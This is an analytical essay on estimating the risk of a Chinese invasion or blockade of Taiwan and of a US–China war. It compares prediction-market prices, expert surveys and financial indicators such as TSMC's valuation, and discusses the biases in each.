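| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus, Feb 2025 | Before 2030 | 25% | 606 | 5.9% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus, Feb 2025 | Before 2035 | 35% | 606 | 4.4% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Manifold, Apr 2026 | Before 2030 | 35% | About 1,000 (play money) | 12% |
| Invasion of any inhabited Taiwanese island | Polymarket, from Orrery, 29 July 2026 | Before 2028 | 13% | $2.3 million | 9.8% |
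| Blockade of Taiwan | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2030 | 40% | 90 | 12% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2035 | 70% | 90 | 13% |
| Active US–China warfare | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2027 | 2.5% | 294 | 2.3% |
| US–China war | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2035 | 15% | 575 | 1.8% |

The two forecasts of direct war between the United States and China work out at about 2% a year. That matches the historical rate of general wars, although the forecasts also cover wars with far fewer deaths. The longer-range forecast fell from 22% in December 2021, as Beck reported, to 15% later. The 22% works out at 1.9% a year, so the fall mostly reflects the shorter time left.

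Forecasts of an invasion vary much more, from about 4% to 12% a year. Polymarket's looser wording, which would count the seizure of Kinmen, explains some of the difference. It doesn't explain Manifold's high figure, because Manifold will settle its market according to how Metaculus resolves its question. Metaculus gave a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028, and Manifold gave 35% before 2030. Both could be right if the chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029, given none before then, were 28%, but it is more likely that the two crowds disagree.

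Manifold's traders also have little reason to push a price like this down. In April 2026, someone certain that China would not invade could have bought "No" at 65 and collected 100 at the start of 2030, a return of 12% a year, but an active trader can hope to earn more on questions that settle within a month.

The blockade forecast deserves less trust than the others. Metaculus showed 40% and 70% from 90 forecasters in June 2025, and the same percentages and number of forecasters five months later. Apparently nobody new had joined, and the existing forecasters had not changed their answers enough to move the result. A blockade is probably more likely than an invasion, since it would hurt China less and is easier to call off, but few people have recently considered whether it is more than twice as likely.

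In November 2025, 59 forecasters gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. Compared with the 25% chance of an invasion by then, this suggests that an invasion would have roughly even odds of success. This comparison is rough because the 13% also includes a takeover without a war, and the two figures are nine months apart.

### Which years look most dangerous?

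Prices for the same event at different deadlines form a term structure, which shows how the risk is spread over time. In April 2026, Polymarket traders paid about 7 cents for a contract on an invasion by the end of 2026 and about 18 cents for one by the end of 2027. These prices imply about a 93% chance of no invasion by the end of 2026 and an 82% chance of none by the end of 2027. Dividing 82% by 93% gives 88%, so if no invasion occurred in 2026, the implied chance of one in 2027 was about 12%.

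The forecast annual hazard rises modestly, from about 10% in 2026 to about 13% in 2027. The unadjusted probabilities, 7% and 12%, are further apart because the 7% covered only the eight or nine months that remained of 2026.

By 29 July, the price of the end-2027 contract had fallen to 13 cents, according to Orrery. If the risk is spread evenly over the remaining 17 months, that price implies a hazard rate of 9.8% a year, or a probability of about 4% for the rest of 2026 and 9% for 2027.

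Warnings about an invasion of Taiwan have long singled out 2027. In 2021 the American admiral Phil Davidson said the threat of an invasion attempt would be manifest within six years, according to *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of such warnings from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. A former head of the CIA has said that Xi ordered the Chinese military to be ready for an invasion by 2027. That order doesn't mean Xi has decided to attack, and by October 2026 US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they believed anti-corruption purges had set back China's forces and that Beijing was waiting to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. Their judgment is compatible with both a price of 13 cents and a probability of 3%.

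The officials and the crowd differ more clearly about how the risk will change in later years. The officials thought that China might consider force after 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which leans towards independence, won again. If they are right, the risk could rise just after the Polymarket contract expires. Forecasters on Metaculus expected it to fall. Their estimates from February 2025 imply a hazard of 5.9% a year until 2030 and 2.9% a year over the following five years. A July 2025 copy of the question on a secondary Metaculus site covers more dates. It implies hazards of about 9% a year until the end of 2027, 7% a year in 2028 and 2029, and 3% a year from 2030 to 2034, though its figures may differ from those on the main site.

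The hazard can fall over time even if forecasters don't expect relations to improve. Suppose a forecaster thinks Beijing is equally likely to be looking for a chance to invade, which would make the risk 10% a year, or to have no such intention, which would make it zero. The forecaster's hazard starts at 5%. After five years of peace, hostile intent seems less likely, and the hazard is down to 3.8% even though nothing in the world has changed. Applying the crowd's hazard for 2027 to an AGI transition in the 2030s would overstate the risk that the same crowd expected in those years.

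### Why a price of 13 cents can mean 8%

A trader who buys a long-dated contract gives up the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that interest is 4% a year, the contract has 20 months to run, and the true chance of an invasion is 12%. Over those 20 months, a dollar in the bank would grow to about $1.07.

Suppose China has a 12% chance of invading and a bank would pay 7% interest over the life of the contract. A "Yes" contract pays a dollar if China invades, so it pays 12 cents on average, and a buyer must pay less than 12 divided by 1.07, or about 11.2 cents, to beat the bank. A "No" contract pays 88 cents on average, so a buyer must pay less than about 82.2 cents, which is possible only when "Yes" costs more than about 17.8 cents. When "Yes" costs between 11.2 and 17.8 cents, neither contract beats the bank on average, so traders who know the true chance have no reason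 to correct the price.

Most of that range lies above 12 cents because betting against an unlikely event ties up far more money than betting on it. Prices for unlikely events in the distant future therefore tend to be too high.

By the same reasoning, the July price of 13 cents, with 17 months to go, means the true chance could be anywhere from 8% to just under 14%, or a hazard of about 6% to 10% a year. The lower end is close to the 5% a year from Metaculus, where forecasters tie up no money. Interest could therefore account for most of the gap between the two sites, even without considering the difference in wording.

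Forgone interest can inflate prices more for later deadlines, so it also distorts how the risk appears to be spread across years. If it inflated both April prices as much as it could, the true chances were about 4% by the end of 2026 and 12% by the end of 2027. The implied chance for 2027 alone would then be 8% rather than 12%.

An exchange can remove the problem by paying interest on open bets, as Polymarket has done for some long-running contracts. If holders of the Taiwan contract earn as much as they would elsewhere, a price of 13 cents implies a probability of 13%. If they earn nothing, the price is consistent with a range of probabilities, and 13% is near the top of that range.

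### Thin trading, disputes and worthless winnings

The market for the Taiwan contract is also small. On the day the price was 13 cents, traders exchanged $16,400, and open offers to buy and sell totaled $224,500. The largest holding on Orrery's list was 198,000 contracts. If those were bets on an invasion, they were worth about $26,000 at that day's price. An investor with that much to spend, or with a strong wish to make a point, could visibly move the price for a while.

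Another Polymarket contract on China shows how easily this can happen. In late November 2026 the exchange opened a market on who will be the next leader of the Chinese Communist Party. *Polymarket purge* (Feng, 2026) recounts how someone on X who claimed inside knowledge wrote that the premier, Li Qiang, would replace Xi in 2027. Li's price more than doubled within 24 hours, to about 15 cents, and Xi's fell below 85. China specialists expect no challenge to Xi. Anyone who shared their confidence could have made more than 17% in about a year by buying Xi's contract, so the interest lost on money tied up in the bet can't explain the price. The market was less than two weeks old and the price may yet correct, but its $1.6 million in trades is close to the $2.3 million for the Taiwan contract. The people who know Chinese politics best are also mostly absent from the market, since mainland China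 bans both cryptocurrency trading and unlicensed gambling.

Traders must also predict how Polymarket will settle the contract. It accepts official confirmation from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of the Security Council, as well as a consensus of credible reporting. If the outcome is unclear, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide. Suppose Chinese coastguards landed on Kinmen, and Beijing called it law enforcement while Taipei called it an invasion. The token holders would have to judge China's intentions, and any who had bet on the outcome would have money at stake. Part of the 13 cents therefore reflects the chance that token holders will call something smaller an invasion. The opposite error is possible too, but when an event is unlikely, there are far more chances for a false yes than for a false no.

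Market prices may also be too low because a dollar could be worth less, or nothing, if the war happens. No one would buy a contract on global nuclear war for profit, because they wouldn't expect to be able to spend the winnings. The effect is small for Taiwan, since only about 2.5% of invasions lead to nuclear war in a forecast discussed below. If winnings were worthless in all of those cases and unaffected in the rest, a contract on an invasion with a true chance of 13% would trade at 12.7 cents.

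Demand for insurance can easily outweigh that discount. An investor with a large stake in TSMC would be much poorer after an invasion of Taiwan, and might pay 15 cents for a contract with an expected payout of 13 cents to insure against that loss. This demand probably raises the price of an invasion contract more than the fear of nuclear war lowers it. The discount would matter much more for a contract on a world war.

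### From an invasion to a US–China war

In October 2024, 1,260 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of a US military response at 65%, with a range from 50% to 75%.

Metaculus' *US Response If China Invades Taiwan 2035* counts a US response only if the United States retaliates with an offensive physical attack on Chinese forces, infrastructure or civilians within 365 days of the invasion. Even a single missile strike or covert assassination would count. Cyberattacks, sending weapons to Taiwan and escorting its supply ships would not.

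The question opened a week after President Biden answered "Yes" when asked whether he would get involved militarily to defend Taiwan. President Trump has made no such promise, but the forecast had slipped only to 62% when McGuire and Ottinger looked at it in *Formosa* during his second term. Joel McGuire, a hobbyist forecaster who did the analysis, thought this too high for an administration so reluctant to fight for other countries, and chose 50%. He went no lower because China might strike American bases and ships first to gain weeks or months in which to overwhelm Taiwan, and the United States would then almost certainly fight.

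McGuire and Ottinger also report a crowd forecast of 37% for an invasion within ten years. Multiplying it by 62% gives a 23% chance that the United States and China fight over Taiwan. The older Metaculus figures, 35% and 65%, also give 23%, and McGuire's own estimates, 25% and 50%, give 12.5%. The direct forecast of a US–China war before 2035 was 15%. It should be higher than all three of these results, because it also covers wars unrelated to Taiwan.

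Part of the gap between 23% and 15% must come from the definitions. The war question probably requires 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so a brief exchange of missiles would count as a response but not as a war. If definitions explained the whole gap, about a third of American responses would have to stay below that threshold. That share seems high when China is already landing an army, though not absurd if the United States limited itself to a few strikes.

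The gap also depends on when the forecasts were made. By November 2025, when the direct forecast was 15%, the Metaculus forecast of an invasion before 2028 had fallen to 10%, half the secondary site's July figure. If the ten-year forecast had fallen by only a third, from 37% to about 25%, multiplying it by 62% would give 15%, and the gap would disappear. The two approaches roughly agree over a shorter period. A 5% annual hazard of invasion gives a 5.4% chance from mid-November 2025 to the end of 2026, and 62% of that is 3.4%, compared with a direct forecast of 2.5% for active warfare over the same period.

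Even with matching dates, 62% may be the wrong number to multiply by, because China is more likely to attack when it expects the United States to stay out. As an invented example, suppose the American president is equally likely to be resolute, with a 90% chance of fighting, or reluctant, with a 30% chance. Averaging the two gives a 60% chance that the United States would defend Taiwan. But if China is three times as likely to invade under the reluctant president, three-quarters of invasions happen under that president, and the United States fights in only 45% of all invasions. The Metaculus question covers only invasions that actually happen, so a careful forecaster would make this adjustment. Many forecasters probably just consider whether the United States would fight if China invaded tomorrow.

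Forecasters also have a weak incentive to be careful here. If China doesn't invade before 2035, which the crowd's own forecasts imply is the most likely outcome, Metaculus will annul the question and nobody will receive a score.

McGuire and Ottinger also estimate that a US–China war over Taiwan would have a 5% chance of going nuclear, mostly through accident or uncontrolled escalation. For example, an American strike on China's anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear ones, and China's response might look like preparation for a first strike. But they note that nuclear powers have accepted humiliating defeats without using nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

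The essay's calculation, 37% × 50% × 5%, gives 0.9%. It combines the crowd's probability of an invasion with McGuire's own probability of American intervention, although the essay attributes both to the crowd. Using the crowd's figure for both steps gives 1.1%, and using McGuire's for both gives 0.6%. In November 2025, Metaculus's direct forecast of nuclear conflict involving the United States, China or Taiwan before 2035 was 1.5%. Only 28 people had contributed to that forecast, so the fact that these numbers are close is weak evidence that any of them is right.

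## What do surveys of scholars and security experts say?

In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2035 at 35%. At the end of that year, 70% of respondents to a survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agreed that China would try to take the island by force within ten years. The 70% is a share of respondents, not a probability, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to. Most expert surveys on war report shares or ratings, which don't translate directly into estimates of risk.

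### The Atlantic Council's yearly survey

The Atlantic Council has surveyed strategists and foresight specialists every autumn since 2022. The latest round ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 447 people from 72 countries took part. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were men.

Aylward and colleagues report that agreement on the Taiwan question rose from 50% to 65% to 70%, and take this as a sign that an attack is becoming more likely. But their comparison starts from the lowest point in the series. *Welcome to 2033* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues) reports that 70% had already agreed in the first survey. The table adds the two rounds in between, from *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) and *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025).

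| Expected within ten years | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 167 | 288 | 357 | 447 |
| China will try to take Taiwan by force | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| The same, "strongly agree" only | 12% | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| Someone will use a nuclear weapon | 31% | 37% | 48% | 22% |
| Another world war | Not asked | Not asked | 40% | Over 40% |

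If the respondents were random samples, chance could easily explain the last rise, from 65% to 70%, but not the fall to 50% or the rebound to 65%. The share who strongly agree gives slightly better evidence that concern has grown since 2024.

Some of the fall in 2023 came from people who answered "don't know". Among those who gave a view, the share expecting an attack fell from about 78% in 2022 to 63% in 2023, then rose to 73% in 2024, so the swings were smaller than in the headline figures. Aylward and colleagues thought that Russia's difficulties in Ukraine and China's economic troubles might have made an attack seem less likely.

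In 2022, 88% of the government employees surveyed expected an attack, but there were only about 26 of them.

In 2024 the Atlantic Council added the question about a world war, which it defined as a multifront conflict among great powers. Of those who expected one in the latest survey, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% in eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. About 18% of all respondents therefore expected a world war to begin around Taiwan or the nearby seas, compared with the 70% who expected an attack on Taiwan. So at most about a quarter of those who expected an attack thought it would set off a world war. The published findings include no figure for a war confined to the United States and China.

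Readers can easily mistake these shares for probabilities. In the summer of 2024 the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20% to 30% and warned of a "period of maximum danger". *Welcome to 2035* cites this as in line with its finding that 40% of respondents expected a world war. But anyone who shared Zelikow's estimate should have answered no to the survey question, since 20% to 30% is below even odds.

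### Do the people who expect AGI also expect war?

In the latest survey, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. The Atlantic Council defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". The same people answered the questions about Taiwan and a world war, so their answers could show whether those who expect AGI are more likely to expect war.

Aylward and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the previous round. Of the respondents who expected a world war, 79% also expected an attack on Taiwan, compared with 65% of all respondents. But the discussion of AI in the latest findings has no such breakdown for AGI and war, and the totals aren't enough to calculate one. If 58% expect AGI and about 41% expect a world war, anywhere from none to about 41% of respondents could expect both. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 24% would. Even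 a large overlap wouldn't show that respondents thought AGI would cause a war, since some may just expect the next decade to be dramatic.

The AGI answers also raise doubt about how closely the respondents follow the evidence. In late 2022, between 57% and 68% expected each of three technologies, including AGI, within ten years. Three years later, after enormous improvements in AI, the share expecting AGI within a decade was still only 58%. The earlier survey defined AGI more loosely, as "human-like intelligence and creativity", which may hide a real rise. Still, most respondents expected AGI by 2036, well before the median date of 2050 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts.

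### An "even chance" of a crisis

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) runs a yearly survey that covers only the next twelve months. In November 2025, CFR sent the *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* to about 15,000 American officials, foreign policy experts and academics, and about 620 replied (Stares, 2025). Respondents rated the likelihood of thirty possible conflicts as low, moderate or high, where moderate meant "an even chance".

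Respondents gave a moderate rating to a severe crisis in the Taiwan Strait, brought on by Chinese pressure and involving the United States and other countries in the region. They gave the same rating to armed clashes between Russia and at least one NATO country. They rated only two scenarios low, one of which was an armed confrontation in the South China Sea between China, the United States and American allies. CFR had placed that scenario in its top tier of priorities a year earlier.

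The Council on Foreign Relations' summary of the results, *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*, restates a moderate rating as a "50 percent chance or higher". By that reading, 28 of the 30 scenarios were at least as likely as not to occur in 2026.

The respondents probably did not mean this literally. If armed clashes between Russia and NATO had a 50% chance every year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 99.9%. Yet only 45% of the Atlantic Council's respondents in late 2024 expected a direct military conflict between Russia and NATO within a decade. The two groups were different, and a brief clash might not count as a conflict, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

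The three-point scale is probably the larger cause. CFR defined a low rating as "improbable to highly unlikely", so a respondent who put the chance of a Taiwan crisis at 30% had no fitting option and might well have chosen moderate. Stares describes the scoring only briefly, but if CFR averages the ratings, a scenario that half the respondents consider improbable and half consider probable will also come out as moderate, even though nobody thinks it has an even chance.

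Each scenario also briefly describes a cause, such as "intensified" Chinese pressure or "increasing Russian provocations". Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because more things have to happen, but people often judge the detailed version more likely. In a study the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a break in US–Soviet relations for any reason, and another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability.

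Even taken literally, a 50% chance of a crisis is compatible with a low chance of war. In the month of the CFR survey, Metaculus put the chance of active US–China warfare before 2027 at 2.5%. If every such war began with a crisis over Taiwan, one crisis in twenty would lead to war.

In its announcement, *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that "unlike other forecasting tools" the survey is meant to help officials decide which conflicts to try to prevent. A rough ranking is enough for that purpose. The 2026 edition was still the latest on CFR's *Preventive Priorities Survey* page in early December 2026.

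### University scholars and China specialists

The most direct question about a US–China war comes from the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary, which polls international relations scholars at American universities. Between September and November 2014, it asked them "How likely is war between the United States and China over the next decade?", to be answered on a scale from 0 to 10. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll III*, about a third of the scholars it had identified (1,395 of 4,187) answered at least one question in the poll. RealClearWorld's *Prospects for a U.S.-Russia War?* (2015) reports that respondents thought a war with China unlikely, and less likely than one with Russia. Neither war had happened when the decade ended in late 2024.

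Unlike the Atlantic Council's question, the TRIP question is about the event that matters most here and lets respondents rate how likely it is. A score of 2 out of 10 isn't quite a 20% probability, but it is much closer to one than "somewhat disagree" is.

TRIP's short polls are usually about current events, so it is hard to build a time series from them. *Snap Poll 17* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine and what it might mean for China and Taiwan. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports scholars' answers about the war with Iran.

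For *Surveying the Experts*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, asked American specialists on China about US–China relations in December 2025. Only 26% agreed that relations were more stable than a year before. About half thought China regarded the United States as a "strategic competitor", and almost as many chose "adversary". These answers describe a hostile relationship but don't measure how likely it is to end in war.

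An earlier CSIS poll came closer to that question. *China Already Expects U.S. Forces to Defend Taiwan* reports that 84% of respondents said Beijing was willing to wait for unification, though not indefinitely, and about 80% felt that Beijing had no coherent plan for achieving it. In a third CSIS survey, published in January 2024, most American and Taiwanese specialists thought China could already blockade Taiwan or impose a quarantine, in which coastguard ships would control traffic to the island. Far fewer thought China could invade.

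This distinction matters for the Atlantic Council's 70%, because its respondents judged whether China would try to take Taiwan "by force". Someone who expects a blockade but no landing might reasonably agree that it would. Metaculus's forecast of a blockade before 2035 was twice its forecast of an invasion, though the blockade forecast was based on few people.

Experts surveyed by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, largely agreed that China was unlikely to invade Taiwan, which is close to the opposite of the Atlantic Council's result. They also tended to think that China wouldn't strike American bases in East Asia before an invasion. The possibility of such a strike was McGuire's main reason for putting the chance of American intervention as high as 50%. The experts disagreed about whether the United States should fight or only send aid.

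The difference from the Atlantic Council's results must come partly from the wording, since "invade" is narrower than "by force". Many of the Defense Priorities questions also offered five answers, from "very high" to "very low", instead of a statement to accept or reject. The choice of experts probably matters too. Defense Priorities doubts the need for American military commitments, which the Atlantic Council has long supported, so the two organisations are unlikely to know the same people.

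### When experts have to give a percentage

In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put it at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year over about 21 years.

At about the same time, 48% of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That figure is hard to compare with the 5% because it is a share of respondents rather than a probability, and because a single weapon fired at empty sea would count as use.

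The study's forecasts also imply a rough upper limit on the chance of a great-power war. If one such war in ten would kill 10 million people with nuclear weapons, the median expert's 5% implies at most a 50% chance of a great-power war by 2045, or 3.3% a year. The median superforecaster's 1% implies at most 10%, or 0.5% a year. The actual probabilities should be lower, because some nuclear catastrophes, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not involve two great powers as this report defines them.

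The result depends heavily on the assumption that one war in ten would become a nuclear catastrophe. If only one in twenty did, the experts' 5% forecast would set no upper limit on the risk of war, while the superforecasters' 1% would still cap it at 20%. The fivefold gap between the two groups won't be settled soon, because even if no catastrophe happens by 2045, that would be consistent with both forecasts.

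### Why so many respondents agree

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The Atlantic Council could measure this tendency by giving half its respondents the opposite statement, that China will not try to take Taiwan by force, and checking whether the answers match. The 70% agreement in its latest survey also combines "strongly agree" with "somewhat agree", which accounted for about 49 of the 70 percentage points. Some of the respondents who somewhat agreed may have meant only that an attack was a serious possibility.

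Small changes in the answer options can greatly affect survey results. In the Atlantic Council's 2022 survey, 3% of respondents expected a terrorist group or other unlisted actor to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The next year the council listed terrorist groups as a separate option, and 20% chose it. Aylward and colleagues acknowledge that the new option may explain part of the increase, but it probably explains most of it.

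Because the Taiwan question covers ten years, the share of respondents who agree is especially sensitive to small differences of opinion. A 6.7% chance of an attack each year adds up to about 50% over ten years, so a respondent who puts the yearly chance at 7.5% should agree that China will attack, and one who puts it at 6.5% should disagree. Crowd forecasts of an invasion fall on both sides of 6.7%, ranging from about 4% to 12% a year.

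Suppose respondents' own probabilities form a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 15 percentage points of the average, and that people agree whenever they think an attack is more likely than not. The shares of 70%, 50%, 65% and 70% would then correspond to average probabilities of about 58%, 50%, 56% and 58%, so the 20-point fall and recovery in agreement would reflect a dip of about eight points in the average probability. If people instead agree once they put the chance above 35%, the latest average would be about 43%, not far from Metaculus's 35%.

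Experts who reply may also differ from those who don't. About 4% of the people CFR contacted replied, compared with a third of the scholars TRIP contacted. If one expert in ten were very worried about war, and worried experts were three times as likely to reply, a quarter of the replies would come from worried experts.

The Atlantic Council draws its respondents from its own network, which has an unusual mix of people. In late 2024, 61% of women but only 44% of men expected someone to use a nuclear weapon. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall figure would have been about 53% instead of 48%. A year later, 48% of respondents from the Global South expected a world war, compared with 40% of everyone else.

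Nobody scores the respondents either, so they lose nothing by exaggerating, whereas a Metaculus forecaster who says 70% when the evidence supports 35% will lose points on average. Some respondents may even see a benefit in giving a high estimate. Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence officer who works at the Atlantic Council, called the rise to 65% "reassuring" because greater awareness of the threat might persuade Taiwan and the United States to prepare for an attack. There is no evidence that respondents exaggerated for this reason, but the survey has no safeguard against it.

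In the introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, Peter Engelke writes that its central purpose is "to provoke deeper thinking" and that the future is impossible to predict.

### Can the surveys still detect a change of mind?

The best argument for these surveys is that most of their faults stay the same from year to year. If the wording always inflates agreement and worried people always reply more often, the reported level will be wrong, but a large change may still be real. The 2023 fall in the Taiwan figure fits this argument because it had sensible causes. So does the rise in the share expecting a direct conflict between Russia and NATO, from 29% in 2023 to 45% in 2024, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

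Rankings may also be informative even if a bias affects every answer. CFR's respondents thought a crisis over Taiwan more likely than a clash in the South China Sea, and the Atlantic Council's respondents most often named the waters around China as the place where a world war would start. Surveys also show what people close to government believe, and those beliefs can affect the risk itself. If American officials are convinced that China will attack, they may prepare in ways that deter Beijing or provoke it.

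The share of respondents expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon fell from 48% to 22% in one year, while the share expecting a world war stayed at about 40%. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist commenting on the findings for the Atlantic Council, suggested that respondents might have become less worried about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. But the share naming North Korea also fell, from 24% to 10%, and the shares naming terrorists and Israel fell by more than half.

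It would be surprising if experts had become so much less worried about four such different actors at once. A change in the question or in the mix of respondents seems at least as likely an explanation, and it could have affected the Taiwan figure too.

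## What do financial prices and risk indexes say?

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they misjudge the danger of war. The discount on assets that a war over Taiwan would ruin should therefore hint at how likely investors think such a war is. Turning that discount into a probability requires assumptions about how much the war would destroy and how strongly investors dislike the risk.

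### From a discount to a probability

Suppose a Taiwanese asset would sell for $100 if war were impossible, but actually sells for $95. The 5% discount has two parts:

discount = probability of war × loss if war comes + premium for bearing the risk

If war would destroy 80% of the asset's value and investors want no premium, the probability is 5% divided by 80%, or about 6%.

Most investors do want a premium, because the war would come when their other investments, and perhaps their jobs, were also in trouble. A dollar would then matter more to them than in peacetime. If it matters twice as much, the same discount implies a probability of only 3.2%. The expected loss (3.2% × 80%) accounts for about 2.6 percentage points of the discount, and the premium accounts for the other 2.4.

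The table shows the probability that a 5% discount implies under different assumptions.

| Loss if war comes | A dollar matters equally in war and peace | Twice as much in war | Three times as much in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The premium also changes over time. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century* links threats of conflict to the extra return investors demand, and finds a weaker link for actual outbreaks. An earlier version, *The Risk Premium of Geopolitical Threats* (2025), suggests that investors may worry less in calm periods and accept a smaller premium. If a discount grows from 5% to 8%, investors may think war has become more likely, or they may have become more nervous about the same probability.

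Shares raise a further problem because they have no end date, so their price reflects the risk of war in every future year. Suppose a share would pay out 4% of its price each year if war were impossible, and a war would permanently cut its payouts by 80%. If the annual hazard of war is h, that risk lowers the share's price by 0.8 × h / (4% + h). A 5% discount then implies a hazard of only 0.27% a year. Metaculus's forecast of an invasion before 2028 works out at 5% a year, which would justify a discount of 44% if that hazard lasted forever, and 26% if it ended after ten years. Investors who believed this forecast and expected such losses should price Taiwanese shares far below similar shares elsewhere.

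"War" may also cover several events with different losses. A blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace. If shareholders lost 40% in a blockade and 80% in an invasion, a 5% discount could mean an 8.5% chance of a blockade and a 2% chance of an invasion, or many other combinations, none of which gives the chance that the United States would fight.

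### TSMC's share price

TSMC, the chipmaker, is the obvious asset to examine because it makes up more than 40% of Taiwan's main share index. In December 2026 its shares traded at 15.8 times the earnings analysts expected over the next year, about 15% below the three-year average of 18.5, according to China Money Network's *TSMC Faces China Risks as Foreign Investors Retreat From Taiwan Shares* (2026). If fear of war explained all of that gap, and war would wipe out 80% of the company's value, the implied probability of war would have risen by 18 percentage points. But investors were also worried about American chip restrictions, Nvidia's future orders and the wider AI boom.

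Comparing TSMC with other companies doesn't solve this. Nvidia and Apple are its customers, and a war that closed its factories would badly hurt them too. If investors marked down all three companies by the same percentage, the comparison would show no war discount.

TSMC's shares also trade in New York, where they cost about 9% more than in Taipei in December, down from more than 20% earlier in the year. Both listings are claims on the same factories, so the gap can't measure the chance of losing them. It might reflect the value of holding shares that are easier to sell in a crisis, in which case fear of war would widen it. The gap narrowed in 2026 as buying by Taiwanese households, support from a government stabilisation fund and limits on short selling raised the Taipei price.

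Ordinary market swings can be as large as the war discount in the worked example. Taiwan's main index fell 4.8% on 25 November 2026, a day after Nvidia lost 6% (林, 2026, *輝達跌8% 台積電ADR挫近7%*). Someone who attributed the fall to war risk would have raised their estimate of the probability of war by six percentage points in one day.

Reuters' *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* (May 2025) reported that the price of a Polymarket contract on an invasion had risen from almost nothing to 12%. If an invasion would cut Taiwanese share prices by 80%, that increase in its probability should have lowered them by roughly 10%. They were down 6% for the year, and tariffs explained much of the selling. Shareholders apparently thought an invasion less likely than the bettors did, or expected to lose less than 80% from one.

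### Options and credit insurance

Options, which pay out if a price moves far enough, look more promising because they have end dates. A two-cent option that paid a dollar if Taiwanese shares lost half their value within a year would suggest that the chance of such a crash was roughly 2% at most. The chance of a war that caused one would be lower.

Option prices can indicate the chance of war only if buyers expect to be paid when war comes. Mukesh Dave, an investment manager Reuters interviewed, said of an invasion of Taiwan, "You can't settle any trades, the currency might disappear altogether". Taiwanese fund managers said investors could insure against a market fall caused by fear of war, but not against war itself. Options on Taiwanese shares may therefore give a better estimate of the chance of such a fall than of an invasion.

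An outsider could easily misread the options market for the Taiwan dollar. TraditionData's *Taiwan dollar surges amid shifting US-China trade sentiment* reports that in May 2025 the currency rose 8% in two days and the implied volatility of one-month options, which is the size of the swings that their prices imply, more than doubled. Traders were paying for protection against a stronger Taiwan dollar, whereas a war would presumably make it collapse, so the jump in volatility was not a sign that they feared war. Traders interviewed for *Taiwan turmoil* blamed speculators and the central bank's failure to act. Even in the calm months beforehand, options that would pay out if the currency fell were no more expensive than those that would pay out if it rose. This suggests that traders saw little danger of a collapse within a month, but the prices don't measure the danger over the next ten years.

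Credit default swaps insure lenders against a borrower's default. The yearly fee, as a share of the debt, is roughly the annual probability of default multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. Ignoring any premium for risk, a fee of 0.5% and a loss of 60% would imply a default probability of about 0.8% a year. For many countries this fee is the easiest figure to find, but Taiwan's government borrows almost entirely in its own currency from lenders at home, so there is little foreign debt to insure and no widely followed swap price.

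Academic work on Taiwanese assets has not produced a war probability either. *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) found that, among exchange-traded funds holding Taiwanese shares, those concentrated in chipmakers had a greater risk of extreme losses than diversified funds. The study mentions cross-strait tension as one possible source of such losses, but the effect of an invasion cannot be measured from past returns because none has occurred.

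### Insurance for the strait

Insurers have to put a price on the risk of war or refuse to cover it. Standard marine and aviation policies exclude war, but customers can pay extra to have it covered, according to Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The price should cover the probability of a claim multiplied by its size, plus costs and profit.

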